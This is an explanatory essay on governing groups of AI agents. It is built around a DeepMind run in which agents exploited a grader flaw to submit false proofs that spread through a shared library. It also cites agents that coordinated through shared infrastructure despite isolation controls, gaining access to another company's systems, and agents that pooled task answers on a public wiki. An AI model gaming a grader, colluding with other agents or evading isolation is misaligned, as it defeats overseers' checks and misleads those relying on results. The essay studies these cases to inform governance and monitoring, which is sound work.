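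The researchers instead treat the library as a commons, a shared resource that its users can spoil. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities look after fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. Communities that succeed over long periods tend to start with mild penalties and raise them for repeated violations. They also have ways to settle disputes, and their members help make the rules they live under.

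DeepMind's warning would have been a weak deterrent even if the agents had believed it, because a cheat whose false proof is rejected is no worse off than an agent with no proof. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 credit and an honest attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the grader catches false proofs with probability *p*, cheating earns 1 − *p* credits on average, which is more than an honest attempt earns unless the grader catches at least 95% of false proofs. If a cheat who was caught also lost four credits earned earlier, cheating would earn 1 − 5*p* on average, and catching 19% would be enough to remove the advantage.

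Penalties could escalate, like the warnings, fines and suspensions in the market experiment. The first could be to remove the false proof and reopen the problem. The second could be to take away credits the agent had already earned, and the third to suspend the agent, which would also affect one with no credits to lose. A mild first penalty limits the harm when an accusation is wrong or when an agent has copied a false proof in good faith.

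Letting agents help to make and enforce the rules is riskier. Suppose they could remove a proof by majority vote. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 objected and 14 used it, so if only those agents had voted, the objectors would have won. But if at least half of the group had to take part, the vote would have failed, because the other 62 agents had noticed nothing. Even without that requirement, the cheats would have won by 20 votes to 18 if six objectors had switched sides.

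Agents may not yet be good at this kind of politics either. Anthropic observes that they work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, but have trouble dealing with peers that persist and have their own goals.

### Why not remove the channels?

The trick spread through the library and through messages. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, the researchers argue against removing these channels. They expect agents without official channels to set up hidden ones, so they would rather provide monitored channels that are attractive enough to use. The whistleblowers also needed the library, because they detected the fraud by reading the proofs in it.

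The mathematics run does not test this argument, since its agents had official channels throughout. Without a library, fewer agents would probably have learned the trick, although those that did would have been harder to catch. The evidence for hidden channels comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes an evaluation where agents coordinated through shared infrastructure despite controls meant to isolate them, and gained access to another company's systems. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and more monitoring.

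Clark reports a separate incident in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a public German wiki, where they pooled answers to a task. Like the agents that adapt to a governor's bans, these groups found a substitute for what the rules prohibited. That is a good reason to keep monitoring agents after closing a channel, but weaker evidence that closing it causes hidden communication, because training may matter more. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Models without that training might look for other channels less often.

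### What one uncontrolled case can support

The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs of the mathematics task. Because those runs used the same design, they cannot show whether the cause was the flaw alone, the race to finish first, the unread complaints or some combination. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for instance by letting agents challenge accepted proofs.

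The share of agents in each group is a poor guide to how another set of agents would behave. All the agents ran on the same model and could influence one another, so a run is closer to one observation than to 100. If the agent that discovered the flaw had reported it instead of using it, the counts might have been completely different. Only 38 of the 100 agents faced the choice, and 63% of them objected, but those 38 may have differed from the other 62 in how much they read or how far they had got.

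The objectors' motives are also unclear. Honest agents stood to gain if the organisers reopened the problems, so self-interest could explain many of the complaints, though it probably does not explain why one agent quit. One whistleblower guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test the agents' alignment, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

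Still, one case can refute a general claim. This run had a clear prohibition, a public record and plenty of honest members, and together they were not enough to keep the group honest.

### When the agents have different owners

DeepMind controlled the agents, the library and the grader, so it could have deleted the false proofs at any time if somebody had been watching. Activity on the German wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out about it, probably because the company stepped in. When agents belong to different owners, there may be nobody with that much control.

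Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare this situation to 100 fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten keep fishing and come home with a catch. If nobody penalises the ten, fewer captains will turn back next time. The converts in DeepMind's run drew a similar lesson within half an hour.

The most obvious governor is the operator of the platform where the agents meet. A marketplace can close an account or keep a deposit after a violation, but it has no power over what the agent does on other platforms. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) notes that a service can block a malfunctioning agent, but the agent can then move on to other services.

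Suppose an agent earns 100 a month on each of 20 marketplaces and could gain 300 by cheating on one of them. A month's ban from that marketplace would cost it 100, which would not deter it even if detection were certain. If all 20 marketplaces honoured the ban, the agent would lose 2,000, and a 15% chance of detection would be enough to cancel the expected gain. But to share bans, the marketplaces have to know that they are dealing with the same agent, or at least the same owner.

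### Names, credentials and records

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes infrastructure that could provide this knowledge. Each agent would have an identifier that works on every platform and leads to a file with its public cryptographic keys. The agent could then sign contracts and payments, and anyone could check the signature. It could also carry signed credentials. For example, a marketplace might certify that a seller had completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent on another platform could verify the certificate. Regulators could revoke credentials, expel offenders from the network and perhaps outlaw trade with unregistered agents.

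Enforcement would have three layers. Automated monitors would watch transactions and flag signs of fraud or manipulation. Other software could then temporarily freeze an account or a payment and gather evidence. Human experts would decide only the most complex or serious cases. All three layers would rely on tamper-proof records of what the agents did.

An identifier alone does not stop an owner from replacing an agent to escape a fine, and Tomašev and colleagues even include disposable identifiers for temporary tasks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore discusses linking agents to people or companies, much as licence plates link cars to drivers. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, proposes credentials that also show what a company has authorised its agent to do. A supplier could check, for example, that a buyer's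 agent was authorised to spend €50,000.

The mathematics run shows a limit of all these proposals. Its library in effect certified every proof it contained, and the certificates were authentic even when the proofs were worthless. A signature shows who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. The agents also had names and a record that everyone could read, and 24 of them interpreted it correctly, but no one had the power to act on it in time.

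A restriction can bind all agents, whoever owns them, when their decisions pass through one physical system. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) proposes this for buildings, where agents working for tenants, owners and operators may have different goals for the same equipment. A computer model of the building would check each command against common rules and block any that broke them. The model can be wrong, so Ghoroghi also asks who would audit it and how an owner could appeal.

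### Dividing powers among institutions

Even perfect enforcement leaves open who should set the rules. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points out that nobody authorises the prices and conventions that emerge from thousands of bargains between agents, even though an owner authorises each bargain. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wanted a single sovereign to end disorder, but Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli would prefer to divide powers among institutions, as markets do. On a stock market, for instance, the exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate and a court can award damages.

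Baronchelli's examples help explain why one kind of power would not be enough. In one experiment, a group of language-model agents developed a strong preference for a particular name, although no agent showed that preference individually. An inspector who tested agents one by one would miss the preference, so somebody needs access to records of the whole group.

In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 employees. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and for $38 when a weaker one did. People with weaker agents did worse in general, yet they rated their deals about as fair as people with stronger agents did. They would have had no reason to complain, so an institution would have to compare deals across many users to find the problem, rather than wait for complaints.

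Other harms happen too fast for either kind of inquiry. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because of automated trading. Somebody has to be able to stop trading immediately, and it is safer if somebody else decides afterwards whether the halt was justified.

Dividing powers can also leave problems unaddressed when each institution leaves them to another. Baronchelli's test is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. Courts may struggle to provide that remedy. Social Europe explains that under liability law they look for an actor, an action and a harm, but the cause of this kind of harm may be spread over thousands of interactions.

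Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, as the law treats a company. This would ensure that someone pays for any harm, but not necessarily the people responsible. If 100 owners had each supplied one of DeepMind's agents and split a penalty equally, owners whose agents had not cheated would have paid 86% of it.

### Cost, privacy and concentration of power

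In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue that oversight has to be continuous because manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep up with agents. Continuous oversight would be expensive even if software did most of the work. If a market handles 10 million honest transactions a day and its monitors wrongly flag one in a thousand, they raise 10,000 false alarms. Even if a second layer of software clears 95% of these, people must still review 500 cases a day. At half an hour each, this takes about 31 full-time reviewers, and the traders affected by the 10,000 false alarms may have had their payments frozen.

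The benefits may also come late. Chan and colleagues note that identifiers for agents are useful only if other parties recognise them, so the first companies to adopt them pay for a system that does little at first. Tools for undoing an agent's mistakes are useful immediately, even if only one company adopts them.

A complete record of what agents do would reveal a great deal about their owners. For example, a seller who learned a buyer's budget could charge more. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method by which an agent can prove that it has enough money without revealing how much. The same method can stop observers from linking an agent's transactions. But graduated sanctions require somebody to be able to make that link, because a governor can punish a third violation more heavily only if it knows that the same agent committed the first two.

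Chan and colleagues would let only authorised parties see owners' identities, for instance for legal action. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) goes further and avoids universal registration. It proposes a way for the company that provides an agent to trace it to its owner, using recognisable text in the content the agent handles. This protects owners whose agents have done nothing wrong, but presumably would not help against somebody who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, without a provider.

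Whoever can revoke an agent's credentials can shut its owner out of the market. A large platform could reject a competitor's agents and call it a safety measure. Tomašev and colleagues recommend open standards that would let agents work across platforms, so that users aren't trapped in "walled gardens". They also warn that people with more money will have more capable agents, win better deals and use the gains to buy even better agents. Identity checks don't prevent this, and the cost of compliance could make it worse by driving out small firms. Dividing powers among institutions helps only if they are independent. A company that supplied the agents, ran the marketplace and issued the credentials would be judging complaints against itself.
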